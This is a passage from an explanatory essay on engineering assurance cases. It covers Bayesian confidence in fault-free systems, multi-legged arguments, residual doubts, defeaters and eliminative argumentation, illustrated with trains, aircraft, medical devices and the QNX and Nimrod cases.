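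### Starting with a system that may have no faults

Dependability researchers combine the two kinds of evidence more closely by using elimination to set the starting point for a statistical calculation. Let P be the assessor's probability, before testing, that the system has no fault that could make it fail in use. Careful design, reviews and the elimination of listed faults can support a high P. Suppose a faulty system would fail on each demand with probability q, independently of other demands.

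A fault-free system is certain to pass n tests, while a faulty one passes them all with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, after n demands without failure,

P(fault-free) = P / (P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ).

With P = 0.9 and n = 5,000, a faulty system with q = 0.001 has only a 0.7% chance of passing every test, so passing them all raises confidence that the system is fault-free to about 0.999. If q is 0.00001, a faulty system has a 95% chance of passing, and confidence rises only to about 0.904.

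The formula also shows that how much testing reduces doubt about the catch-all hypothesis depends on how often an unlisted fault would cause a failure. After the tests for the three listed faults, Ana was 91% confident in the train's brakes and Ben was 77% confident, because they disagreed about how likely an unlisted fault was. Suppose the brakes then make 5,000 representative stops without failing. If an unlisted fault would cause a failure once in 1,000 stops, Ana's confidence rises to 99.9% and Ben's to 99.8%, and they almost agree. If it would cause a failure once in 100,000 stops, their confidence barely changes, to 91% and 78%.

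A rare fault may also matter less, because it is unlikely to cause a failure soon. Rushby gives the chance of getting through a further n demands as

P(no failure in n demands) = P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ,

where P is now the assessor's current confidence that the system is fault-free. With P at 0.904 and q at 0.00001, the chance of another 5,000 demands without failure is about 99.5%. Over a much longer period the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first does not. However long the system is in service, the chance that it never fails is at least P. Statistical testing alone cannot support such a prediction.

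### The least favourable failure rate

Assessors rarely know q, and conservative Bayesian inference lets them proceed without guessing it. The assessor states only the beliefs she is willing to commit to, such as P = 0.9, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. Rushby reports that Strigini and Povyakalo found the worst-case prior for this problem. It requires only P and the number of successes so far, and it yields a prediction that cannot be too optimistic, provided P is right and the tests match real use.

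The least favourable q is an intermediate value. Suppose P is 0.9 and the system has handled 5,000 demands without failing. If q is 0.001, the chance that it handles the next 5,000 is 99.9%, because a fault that causes failures this often would almost certainly have shown up already. If q is 0.00001, the chance is 99.5%, because the fault will probably not cause a failure in the next 5,000 demands either. The chance is lowest, at 97.4%, when a faulty system fails about once in 7,000 demands, because such a fault could easily have caused no failure in the first 5,000 demands and still cause one in the next 5,000. Spreading belief over several values of q never gives a lower figure.

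The table gives this worst-case chance for different values of P. For comparison, it includes Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who starts out ignorant of the failure rate and gives no special weight to the possibility that the system has no faults.

| Further demands | Ignorant observer | P = 0.5 | P = 0.9 | P = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many as it has already handled | 50% | 82.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
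| 9 times as many | 10% | 60.3% | 92.9% | 99.3% |
| 99 times as many | 1% | 51.6% | 90.5% | 99.1% |

Even an assessor who is only 50% confident that the system is fault-free can predict much more than the ignorant observer. But an assessor who gives no credence to the system being fault-free, and makes no other assumption, gets a worst-case prediction of zero. Testing then supports a prediction only if she assumes something more about q.

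Rushby uses this method to explain how regulators can certify aircraft whose required failure rates are too low to verify by testing. He treats each flight as a demand. He reports that, for P above 0.9, the predicted chance of survival stays well above P if an aircraft type has already completed more than a tenth of all the flights it will ever make. At exactly a tenth, the worst case for P = 0.9 is 92.9%, only modestly higher than P.

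The evidence can then build up in stages. A thousand test flights without a critical failure support a prediction about the next 9,000, and if those also go well, all 10,000 support a prediction about the next 90,000. The chance of any failure over all the stages, however many there are, is at most 10%. Rushby says he knows of no other credible scientific account of how assurance and certification work in practice.

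The account depends on accepting a P of about 0.9, and on passengers travelling on the flights that supply most of the evidence. Rushby points out that if regulators approved ten types of aircraft on this basis, they should expect about one to have faults. Those faults might never cause an accident, but regulators cannot determine from the statistics whether the risk is acceptable.

### Arguments with two legs

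Engineers can also support a claim with a multi-legged argument, in which each leg is a separate argument that could support the claim by itself. The idea comes from engineering, where a second braking system can stop a train if the first fails. A British defence standard, for example, suggested a logical proof as one leg and statistical testing as the other.

The keypad case has two legs, the design review and the user logs. In 2013, Goodenough and colleagues were still investigating why arguments with two legs seem to give more confidence. One reason that fits their approach is that each leg can remove doubts that the other leaves open. In Goodenough's software example, a tool examined the code for a system whose failure rate had to be below one in 1,000 demands. Suppose the engineers add a second leg, in which the system passes 4,603 random tests.

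| Possible problem | Examining the code | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| A coding error causes one failure in a million demands | May find it | Will almost certainly miss it |
| A timing error causes one failure in 500 demands | Cannot find it | Will almost certainly expose it |
| The specification is wrong | Cannot find it | Will miss it if the oracle relies on the same specification |
| The tests are unlike real use | Does not matter | May make the result irrelevant |

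The two legs together cover more than either does alone, but a wrong specification could defeat both.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a simplified model of an assessor's beliefs to find out how much this matters. The claim is that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. In one leg, the system passes thousands of random tests. In the other, verifiers check that the system meets its specification. The model allows for the specification or the oracle to be wrong, and these errors may occur together. It also assumes, pessimistically, that any system passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

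With one plausible set of beliefs, each leg alone leaves the assessor with 12% doubt, and the two together leave 4.5%. The second leg removes almost two-thirds of the doubt left by the first, but if the two doubts were independent, multiplying them would give only 1.4%.

The relation between the two possible errors can greatly affect how much doubt remains. In another example, the assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. The two legs together leave 0.02% doubt if the oracle would still be right in that case, and 9.8% if it would be wrong too. Engineers planning a second leg should therefore pay close attention to where the oracle comes from. For a train, they might ask experienced drivers to judge whether each stop was acceptable, rather than compare it with the document that the programmers used.

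An assessor also cannot calculate the combined confidence from the confidence in each leg. Littlewood and Wright could easily split their two-legged model into single legs, but they found no standard way to combine single legs into a two-legged model, because the separate legs contain no information about how their errors are related.

### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright found that adding a second leg to an argument can sometimes lower confidence, even if that leg would have raised confidence by itself. In their example, a system passes 10,006 tests and also passes verification. They had expected a second leg to work like a second, independent braking system on a train, which makes the train safer or at worst no safer.

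| Evidence | Confidence that the system meets the target | Chance that the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 0.034% |
| Verification only | 96.6% | 3.9% |
| Testing only | 99.96% | 0.042% |
| Both | 96.7% | 3.7% |

The assessor in this example is almost certain the specification is right. But she expects nearly every system to have some fault, however small, and gives only a 1% chance that this one is perfect. If the specification is right, an imperfect system will pass verification only about five times in a million, so a pass is surprising. If the specification is wrong, every system passes. Once the tests are complete, a pass is about 92 times as likely with a wrong specification as with a right one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the specification is wrong rises from 0.042% to 3.7%.

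This also undermines the test results. The assessor believes that if the specification is wrong, the oracle almost certainly is too, and a wrong oracle would have reported 10,006 successes however badly the system had performed. Similarly, if a programmer's code passes a strict check that hardly any code passes at the first attempt, a colleague may reasonably wonder whether the check is working.

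The assessor initially thought there was a 20% chance that the system was bad. Verification alone raises confidence because it is strong evidence against that possibility. But the tests had already removed nearly all of that doubt, so verification added little except a reason to suspect the specification.

Littlewood and Wright attribute the effect to the tests, which first increase doubt about the oracle and therefore about the specification. But in their figures, the tests raise the chance of a wrong specification only from 0.034% to 0.042%, and nearly all the remaining increase comes from verification.

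Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of the beliefs in this example look unrealistic, especially the near-certainty that the specification is right. The pessimistic assumptions also strengthen the effect, since in practice some bad systems would fail verification even against a flawed specification. They take no position on whether real experts judging real systems would ever meet the problem. The example gives engineers a reason to ask how else a second leg's success could be explained before adding one, but not a reason to avoid adding one.

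Testing can lower confidence without a second leg. In another of their examples, 17,921 successful tests reduce confidence in a claimed failure rate from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a long run makes a broken oracle more likely. This cannot happen if the claim is that the system never fails. A perfect system is certain to pass, so

P(perfect, given a pass) = P(perfect) / P(pass),

which cannot be less than P(perfect). Successful tests can still be poor evidence that a system is perfect, but they are never evidence against it.

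### What the combination takes on trust

The calculations cannot supply P. In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby treat confidence in an assurance case as a subjective judgement, preferably reached by consensus among assessors. They say assessors can combine this confidence with the absence of failures in testing or early use to obtain worst-case estimates of long-term reliability.

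P can vary considerably depending on how assessors derive it from the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying confidence in the subclaims, or adding up the doubts about them, but they no longer do so in general because the results were always very low. Multiplication gives a P of 0.82 for an argument with 20 independent subclaims, each held with 99% confidence, and 0.37 for one with 100. Their newer rules usually give higher figures.

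Writing a better assurance case does not necessarily justify a higher P either. Bloomfield and Rushby stress in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that a case can only set out the reasons to believe a system is safe. Those reasons must come from how engineers conceived and designed it. If they write the case after building the system, they may find that some of the reasons they need do not exist.

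A regulator could check P against experience. If 29 similar systems had passed the same kind of assessment and none had proved faulty, she could claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such systems are fault-free. But few industries build 29 comparable systems before they need to decide about the next one. Even with that many, she would need to know that the systems were similar enough and had been in service long enough for rare faults to appear.

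Assessors must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose an assessor starts with P = 50%, and a faulty system would fail once in 10,000 demands. After 5,000 successful tests, her confidence should be 62%. If she first raises P to 62% because of the tests, then enters the same 5,000 successes into the formula, she gets 73%. This mistake is easy to make because the assurance case she uses to choose P will often include the test results.

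Finally, the tests must match real use. Littlewood and Wright assume a perfect match in their model, though they call this unrealistic. Suppose any fault in the brakes would act only on ice, and none of the test stops took place on ice. A faulty train would then pass every test, just as a fault-free one would, so P stays at 0.9 however many stops succeed. If the assessor doesn't notice this and uses the formula, assuming that a faulty train fails once in 1,000 stops, she will calculate a confidence of 99.9% after 5,000 successful stops.

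The original 0.9 came from other evidence, so poor tests do not by themselves undermine it. If the engineers considered ice when they designed and analysed the brakes, she may still have good reason to be 90% confident in them. If nobody thought of ice at either stage, both P and the update are too high, and neither calculation will show the error.

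## What should be done about the doubts that remain?

Engineers may think of testing brakes on ice but have a test track that never freezes. The doubt stays open, but because they have identified it, they can investigate it, estimate how much it matters and decide whether to live with it. If nobody thinks of ice, they will not test the brakes on it, and they can only prepare in general ways, such as asking outsiders to look for missed doubts, leaving a margin for error and monitoring the system in use.

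### Dealing with a doubt on the list

The obvious response to an open doubt is to gather more evidence, but engineers have to decide where to look. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, give the example of a complex algorithm. The engineers are 90% confident that they ran and recorded some tests correctly, but the tests give only 17% support to the claim that the algorithm is correct. They also have a mathematical proof, which would fully support the claim. No expert has checked it yet, so they are only 50% confident in it. If the tests and the proof are independent, and nothing else supports the claim, confidence in the algorithm is

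1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.50 × 1) ≈ 57.7%.

Perfect test records would raise the total only to 58.5%. If an expert's review raised confidence in the proof to 90%, the total would be 91.5%, so the engineers should spend their money on the expert.

New evidence may instead confirm the doubt. Goodenough and colleagues imagine a system that sometimes fails at low temperatures, so its engineers can no longer claim without qualification that it works reliably. They can fix the system or narrow the claim by telling customers not to use it below freezing. The failed test then no longer counts against the claim.

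Narrowing the claim usually costs less than fixing the system, but the system still fails in the cold. Someone else now has to keep it out of the cold, and that person may never have read the assurance case. A railway with hard winters would also have little use for a train it could not run in cold weather.

*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) proposes that engineers may treat a claim without strong evidence as an assumption only if they can reliably enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond. If the matter is beyond their control, it must be reasonable to demand that somebody else controls it. For example, "The train never runs below freezing" would pass this test if the controller refused to start the train in frost. Stating the restriction on page 90 of the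 manual probably would not be enough.

In the paper's example, software looks for cracks in photographs of a structure, and the claim is that it finds them as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. The software has matched experts who looked at the same photographs, but experts might find more cracks on the structure itself than in photographs, and nobody has strong evidence either way. Hafver and colleagues therefore class the top claim as uncertain. They are willing to assume that the photographs cover every area the expert would have inspected, because someone can check this.

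Hafver and colleagues' general rule is that nobody should accept an argument while any claim in it remains uncertain. This makes it hard to dismiss an awkward doubt, but it can hide small ones, because a claim counts as true when the evidence for it is strong, even if it is not conclusive. An argument could therefore pass with many small doubts spread across its claims.

### When is a gap acceptable?

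Some doubts are impossible to remove and unsuitable as assumptions. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, use the term "assurance deficit" for any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence. They recommend separating the safety argument, which deals with hazards, from a confidence argument, which explains why anyone should trust the safety argument. For each assertion in the safety argument, the confidence argument should convince a sceptic of three things:

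- There are grounds for thinking the assertion is probably true.
- The engineers have identified the remaining gaps.
- Those gaps are too small to cause concern.

Suppose the engineers claim that a program will always return a value, but they have not analysed the code for infinite loops, which would keep it running forever. Hawkins and colleagues ask how likely the analysis would be to find such a loop. If this is very unlikely, the missing analysis matters little. The engineers need some basis for that estimate, such as how often the same analysis found loops in their earlier programs. If the analysis takes only an afternoon, they should do it rather than estimate what it would find.

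A gap can also be acceptable if the argument would hold whatever the missing evidence showed. Suppose a separate timer applies the train's brakes whenever the program takes more than half a second to answer. An infinite loop would then delay the train but not prevent it from stopping. The safety argument barely depends on the missing analysis, but it does depend on the timer, which needs good evidence too.

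Bloomfield and Rushby use "residual doubts" for identified doubts that engineers have not eliminated. In Assurance 2.0, the importance of such a doubt depends on its risk, which is the likelihood of a failure multiplied by its cost. A 1% chance of a fault that would cost £10,000 carries a risk of £100. A 0.1% chance of one that would cost £50 million carries a risk of £50,000, so it deserves far more attention even though it is less likely. In a 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby sort the risks into four levels:

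| Level | Meaning | May it remain at the final assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt carries a risk above the threshold for concern | No |
| Minor | Each doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Only if the group is manageable |
| Manageable | The number and combined severity of a group of minor doubts keep it below the threshold | Yes |
| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind together are below the threshold | Yes |

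Tools that examine code without running it may raise alarms they cannot settle, and the people who review those alarms may make mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby give this as an example of a minor doubt, and suggest that 10 such doubts might be acceptable but 100 would not. Warnings about coding style would usually be negligible. A suspicion that a step in the reasoning is wrong can never count as a residual doubt, and the engineers must investigate it.

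Getting these levels right matters a great deal because Bloomfield and Rushby leave residual doubts out when they judge whether an argument is sound. They acknowledge that this means becoming confident that a system has no faults while ignoring doubts that might reveal some. They therefore require engineers to show that each doubt would still carry little risk if the engineers had misjudged it and the worst happened.

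This is feasible for some doubts. For example, engineers can use past records to estimate how often more sensors will fail than the system can tolerate. The consequences of a wrongly dismissed alarm are much harder to predict, because the error behind it could be almost anything. For now, Bloomfield and Rushby rely on experts to judge both the risks and the threshold, so two groups could disagree about whether the same doubt is acceptable.

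### Small doubts add up

Suppose an assurance case contains 20 open doubts, each with a 1% chance of being justified. Any one of them might look acceptable. The chance that at least one is justified could be as high as 20%, if no two of them can be justified together. If they are independent, it is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

An assessor who approves doubts one at a time can therefore end up accepting a total that she would have rejected if she had seen it at the start.

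Bloomfield and Rushby derive a similar limit for a whole argument. If the logic is valid, the top claim can be false only if a step overlooks a possibility, the evidence is misleading, or a step does not apply to this particular system. The probability that the claim is false is therefore at most the sum of all doubts of these three kinds. This limit holds only if the engineers have identified all the doubts.

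Small doubts of the same kind can add up quickly. Suppose a tool raises 400 alarms about the code for the brakes, and each alarm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real but dismissed by the reviewer. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that the reviewer dismisses at least one real alarm is 33%. A second reviewer who independently catches nine out of ten of these mistakes would cut this to about 4%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using a better tool or a different kind of analysis, which may be safer than adding a second reviewer trained the same way as the first.

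The number of doubts is still only a rough guide to the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the vision system of a self-driving car, which might misread scenes for many different reasons, each rare, and so fail quite often overall. But if it misreads one video frame and reads the frames before and after correctly, the mistake may not affect how the car drives.

### One doubt in many branches

Doubts are not always independent. Hobbs and his co-authors began their work after someone discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration, when the safety case had already been sent out. The discovery cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, in many branches of the argument. Safety cases are usually trees, with no links between evidence on different branches, so the diagram did not show how much depended on a single instrument.

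A shared cause can make the total doubt look small. If 20 tests each carry a 1% doubt because they all used the same instrument, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1%, compared with 18% if the doubts were independent. But if the instrument is faulty, all 20 results become unreliable together. The engineers may have thought their case could survive the loss of one or two tests, but discovering this fault could leave them with almost no evidence.

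Hobbs and colleagues propose labelling each item of evidence with the people who produced and approved it, the equipment they used and the relevant dates. A computer program can then search for suspicious patterns and calculate how far confidence would fall if a particular person's work were unreliable. They tried this on an example train-control system whose safety case had 42 items of evidence. The program found that a reviewer named Jane Green had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after it was submitted. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and doubting her approvals cut confidence in the top claim by 67.68%.

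Three hours may be plenty of time to read 29 pages, and the percentage depends on confidence figures that people had to supply. Hobbs and colleagues accept that such figures are only starting points. Even so, the developers can learn from the result, before they issue the case, that having someone else check some of Green's approvals would be a good use of time. No set of labels will cover every connection, since a flaw could also come from the supplier of an instrument or of one of its components.

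### Preparing for doubts that nobody has raised

Engineers can't know that a list of doubts is complete, but they can make it harder to miss an important one. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) quotes the inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, who concluded that everyone involved in the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years. They had let enumerative evidence replace a search for doubts, and they treated the safety case as a box-ticking exercise.

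Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, tries to prevent this by having developers identify possible challenges after adding each level to the argument and deal with them before going further. An independent review follows once the case is ready, and may also take place earlier. In Hawkins's example of an insulin pump, the first level covers the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. A reviewer could ask at that point whether anything else might harm a patient, while the design is still easy to change. As Ben found with the brakes, the value of such a review depends on how likely the reviewers are to notice what the developers missed.

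A safety margin can help even if every reviewer misses the fault. The train travelling at 40 metres per second needed 880 metres to stop and had 1,000 metres before the signal. The spare 120 metres will absorb an extra delay of three seconds, or a 13% loss of braking power, whether the cause is grit, a software error or something nobody has imagined. If the driver had to brake 200 metres earlier, the train could lose 29% of its braking power and still stop in time. But larger margins usually mean fewer trains on the line, and no margin is enough if the brakes fail completely.

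Engineers can also add an independent safeguard. In Hobbs and colleagues' example, one computer calculates when the train should speed up or slow down, and a separate monitor makes a much cruder calculation. If the monitor detects an unsafe command, it stops the train, whatever caused the main computer's mistake. But a stationary train can be a hazard to others on the line, so the monitor also introduces a new doubt.

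Staged release limits the harm from a fault that gets past all these measures. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that on the first day a regulator needs confidence only in the first few months and the first few aircraft.

Suppose a fault that nobody has identified makes a train's brakes fail once in 10,000 stops, and each train makes 100 stops a day. Investigators need a week after the first failure to find the cause, and the trains keep running while they look. The railway should expect 0.7 further failures during that week if it has ten trains in service, and 14 if it has 200.

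As with statistical testing, this works only if the first trains meet the same conditions as the later ones. The railway also has to be willing to stop the release, which becomes harder once it has sold tickets for the full service.

### Changing the case as evidence arrives

An assurance case should change if evidence keeps arriving after the release. Diemert and colleagues call their approach incremental assurance. The case includes the evidence the engineers already have and a plan for what they will add later and how each addition should affect confidence. For a small piece of software, code inspection and tests might justify moderate confidence that it has no defects, and adding a mathematical proof would raise that confidence to high.

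Their main example comes from experience with an air traffic control system that Raytheon Canada built for Nav Canada, which manages the country's airspace. Controllers give each aircraft a code, which the software uses to identify it. If two aircraft have the same code, the system could display one aircraft's altitude as the other's, and controllers might let them fly too close together. The engineers therefore want to show that no duplicate lasts longer than a set number of seconds.

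One reason for doubt is that an aircraft may arrive from another airspace with a code already in use. The engineers answer that the system will detect the duplicate and that someone will correct it in time. They support the detection claim with software tests, simulations and data from past operations. A reviewer could still object that the simulations did not cover a wide enough range of conditions.

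The engineers can show that they based the simulations on real operations, but they do not yet have an analysis showing that the simulations cover the hazardous situations they have identified. Under their predefined rules, confidence in the coverage is low without this analysis and high with it. This low confidence carries up through the argument, so they cannot claim high confidence that they have dealt with duplicate codes on arriving aircraft.

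A reader can see which piece of evidence is missing and what difference it would make. Because the engineers wrote the rule beforehand, they will also find it harder to adjust the standard to suit the result. Still, the step from low to high seems generous, because the missing analysis would cover only hazardous situations that someone had identified. It also would not settle a separate doubt in the same example, that the simulation models might not represent the real system.

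An assurance case can become weaker after release even if the system does not change. Hobbs and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that has reacted correctly to traffic lights over many hours of driving in the United States and Europe. In Québec it meets a horizontal traffic light with square lamps, or it follows a truck carrying traffic lights. The structure of the argument is the same, but the engineers now know that their evidence was incomplete and should have less confidence in the argument.

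Much of the guidance on safety cases has concentrated on the design of a system rather than its operation, according to Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*. A case may also assume that the customer will maintain the system properly, which no test before delivery can show.

*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) addresses this with a version of the Certus language in which confidence can depend on measurements from the system in use. Before release, the engineers decide how much confidence they need to deploy the system. They also set criteria for keeping it in operation, then monitor their confidence and decide how to respond if it falls. For the train, they might measure every stopping distance and lower their confidence from "high" to "low" if more than one stop in 1,000 took over 900 metres. The railway could then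 reduce the speed limit until someone found the cause.

This measurement, like a device that detects weak braking, can reveal unlisted faults before a train passes a signal. Diemert evaluated Certus through several analyses and a case study, which is a reasonable test of whether the method can work. It would take longer experience to show whether operators act on the warnings, especially when they should take a profitable system out of service.

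### Who may accept a doubt?

Developers usually know the most about a doubt, but they also have the most to gain by calling it minor. Bloomfield and Rushby give the final judgement to assessors, who review the case without repeating all the developers' work. They recommend that each assessment end with a "sentencing statement", in which the assessor judges the system adequately safe, judges it unsafe, or finds the case insufficient to decide. The assessor should also declare that she understands the system, has actively explored doubts and has identified what evidence could prove the claim wrong.

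Stating the remaining doubts explicitly makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else has checked. It does not settle how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a question of values. For the insulin pump, Hawkins defines "adequately safe" as having reduced the risk from every hazard as low as reasonably practicable. People can agree on the size of a risk and still disagree about how much money is reasonable to spend reducing it. The patients who will use the pump may also disagree with the company that would have to redesign it. This is a good argument for letting a regulator, or someone else who answers to the public, set the threshold before anyone knows which doubts will remain.

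Writing doubts down does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that it missed the main dangers and was almost worthless as a safety tool. He also concluded that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the aircraft's loss. Hawkins takes this as a reason to improve how safety cases are prepared rather than abandon them. He criticises the habit of writing the case after the design is finished, when it can no longer influence the design and there is more pressure to show that the system is safe.

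The newer methods have not yet been shown to lead to better decisions. Hawkins illustrates his with a simple example, and Hafver and colleagues say they have yet to test theirs on real cases. Diemert notes that little is known about whether practitioners have adopted the existing methods for assessing confidence.

A record of a doubt is more likely to affect a decision if it commits someone to do something. The note "Ice: minor residual doubt" leaves the railway free to run its trains as before. The engineers could instead write that the operations manager will keep the trains off the mountain line in winter until the trains have made 46 successful stops on ice. An assessor could then check in January whether trains were running on that line, and ask for the results of the 46 stops.

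## Is it better to argue for the claim or against the doubts?

Engineers with a list of doubts must still decide how to use it in the assurance case. In eliminative argumentation, the argument consists of refuting those doubts. In Assurance 2.0, engineers argue directly that the system is safe and use defeaters to test that argument. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) compares the two approaches using the example of a newly installed electric light.

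### One light, two arguments

Suppose an electrician wants to show that a light works. She has tested the bulb, the switch and the wiring, and can use the results in either form of argument.

| | Arguing for the claim | Arguing against the doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The light works | The light is faulty |
| Next step | The bulb, the switch and the wiring all work | The bulb, the switch or the wiring is faulty |
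| What the tests must show | Each part works | No part is faulty |
| Completeness | The light needs nothing else in order to work | Nothing else could make the light faulty |
| Conclusion | The light works | The light is not faulty, so it works |

The positive argument relies on the rule that if all three parts work, the light works. The negative argument relies on the rule that if the light is faulty, at least one part is faulty. These rules are logically equivalent because both exclude only the case of a faulty light with three good parts. The electrician therefore needs the same evidence for either argument. If the power supply has failed, both arguments go wrong in the same place.

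The negative rule is easily written backwards, as "if any part is faulty, the light is faulty". An electrician who finds a broken switch can use this rule to conclude that the light is faulty. But if she finds nothing wrong with the three parts, she can't use it to conclude that the light works, because the rule allows for other causes of failure. Logicians call that invalid inference denying the antecedent. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that engineers risk this mistake when they turn a positive argument into a negative one. The reversal is safe only if the rule holds in both directions, so that the light works when all three parts work and only then. A fitting with two bulbs would not meet this condition, since the light could stay on after one bulb blew.

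Each form makes different things easy to overlook. With a positive argument, the electrician may feel finished once all three parts have passed. But the tests show only that the light works today, and the customer presumably wants it to go on working. Someone listing possible faults would be more likely to think of a bulb that is about to wear out, but may never state what the light is for. A light with no broken parts could still be too dim for a staircase, and nobody will list dimness as a fault until someone has decided how bright the light should be.

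A positive argument can go wrong when a system has a backup. Suppose a train has two sets of brakes, either of which can stop it. The engineers have to show that the train stops safely with the first set alone, with the second set alone and with both. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance which of two such systems will be working, and that two working systems might interfere with each other. Engineers who argue that only one set has to work, and show only that the first does, leave out the other two situations. In the negative form, each of the three situations is a way for the train to be unsafe, and the engineers must refute them all.

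### The best reason for each form

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight. Engineers who set out to show that a system is safe usually believe that it is, as the people behind the Nimrod's safety case did. In eliminative argumentation, they have to argue that the system is unsafe. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, describes this as a positive use of confirmation bias, because the engineers will then look for evidence that the system is unsafe.

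The best reason to use the positive form is that it states what must be true for the system to be safe, which exposes gaps in the reasoning. If the electrician writes that the light needs only a bulb, a switch and wiring, a reader can object that it also needs power. A list of refuted faults does not explain how the light works, so it is harder for a reader to notice what is missing. Eliminative cases can also state their inference rules, but such a rule may cover only the identified hazards, as in the example of the train's brakes.

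These reasons apply to different stages of the work. Looking for doubts helps engineers find problems, while a positive argument helps an assessor follow the reasoning. Engineers can do both, and Assurance 2.0 more or less calls for this. It also lets people who prefer the negative form attach a defeater that states the exact opposite of the top claim, such as "the light is faulty", and then refute it. The dispute is therefore less about logic than about which approach helps engineers find more real flaws.

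### Defeaters of defeaters

Suppose the electrician has written the positive argument, and a colleague objects that the three parts may work now but soon fail. His objection is a defeater for the side-claim that the electrician has considered everything that matters. The bulb, the switch or the wiring might wear out, and each possibility is sufficient grounds for his objection. The electrician replies that the bulb is an LED, which lasts a long time. Her reply is a defeater of a defeater and removes one of his grounds, but the switch and the wiring could still wear out, so his objection remains open.

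Under the rules of Bloomfield et al., a claim can be true, false or unsupported. An open objection makes the claim it challenges unsupported, even if nobody has investigated the objection. An objection that proves correct usually also makes the claim unsupported rather than false. For example, the colleague may be right that the electrician ignored the future, but this does not show that the light will fail.

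A reply to a defeater must add something new. If one engineer claims that the light works, a second denies it and a third denies the denial, they have no more evidence than when they started. The electrician avoids this by challenging one of the grounds for the objection and adding a fact about the bulb.

The objection in this example is a good one. The electrician can revise her claim to say that the light works now and should keep working for a stated time, and add evidence about how long the parts last. The objection no longer applies to the revised case, but she can keep it as a comment for later readers.

 

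Bloomfield and colleagues' software treats every step of an argument as sound until somebody attaches a defeater to it. They prefer this to a tick box because a defeater records why a step is wrong. But a step that nobody has read can look the same as one that three reviewers have studied, so it would help to record who has checked each step.

People also disagree about whether assessors should see the doubts that developers have already refuted. Bloomfield et al. quote their colleague Shankar, who says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". But an assessor with doubts of her own may want to know whether the developers considered them. The software lets her show or hide the refuted defeaters.

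In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping records of doubts, because rejected challenges can be as informative as accepted ones and poor records make it easier to game an audit. They reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for recording a doubt, including who raised it, why it matters, how the engineers answered it and what risk remains. They applied their cards to two case studies but have not yet tested them with users.

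### What BlackBerry QNX found

BlackBerry QNX's operating system has safety certificates for use in cars. The company prepared assurance cases for it in 2010 and every year from 2012 to 2016. Its engineers wrote each argument twice. One version used Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing an argument as a diagram, because outside auditors expected it. The other used a Bayesian belief network, a model that combines probabilities, to convince the company's own safety engineers. All these cases satisfied the auditors.

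For the 2018 certification, the engineers kept the diagrams but used them to record doubts and eliminate them. According to Hobbs, who works for the company, they found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. They could fix some immediately. Others required changes to the company's procedures and led to thirteen formal requests for the certification body to accept a plan for fixing them over time.

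One problem concerned an automated check that programmers had to run on every code change before a colleague reviewed it. In earlier years, the engineers asked whether programmers were publishing the results. The programmers said yes, and a random audit supported this. In 2018 the engineers asked whether anyone could think of a time when the results had not been published. Some programmers then said that they did not always publish new results when a reviewer sent code back for changes. This had bothered them for some time, but they had not thought it serious enough to report.

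Raising other doubts revealed that bulletins about safety-related bugs sometimes reached customers late, and that a set of tests did not properly represent the random errors that occur in real use.

This is good evidence that the wording of a question matters, but weaker evidence for the negative form of argument, because engineers could ask the same question while writing a positive case. Hobbs notes that ordinary audits could have found all the problems he describes, though they did not.

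QNX also had no comparison group. By 2018 its engineers had years of experience with these cases, and some of the problems may have arisen only after 2016. Hobbs does not report how many hours the search took, or how many problems a fresh team would have found by the old method. He reports that writing one case instead of two saved a lot of work, but the saving came from dropping the second version. A company that tried the method and found nothing would also have had less reason to publish.

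Other reports show that engineers can use eliminative argumentation on real systems. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a practitioner's account by Diemert and Joyce (2020) as a report of successful use. In 2023, Millet, Diemert and colleagues described an assurance case with 509 nodes for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. A single case like this can show that the method can be used for a large argument, but not how many flaws the engineers missed or whether another method would have found as many as they did.

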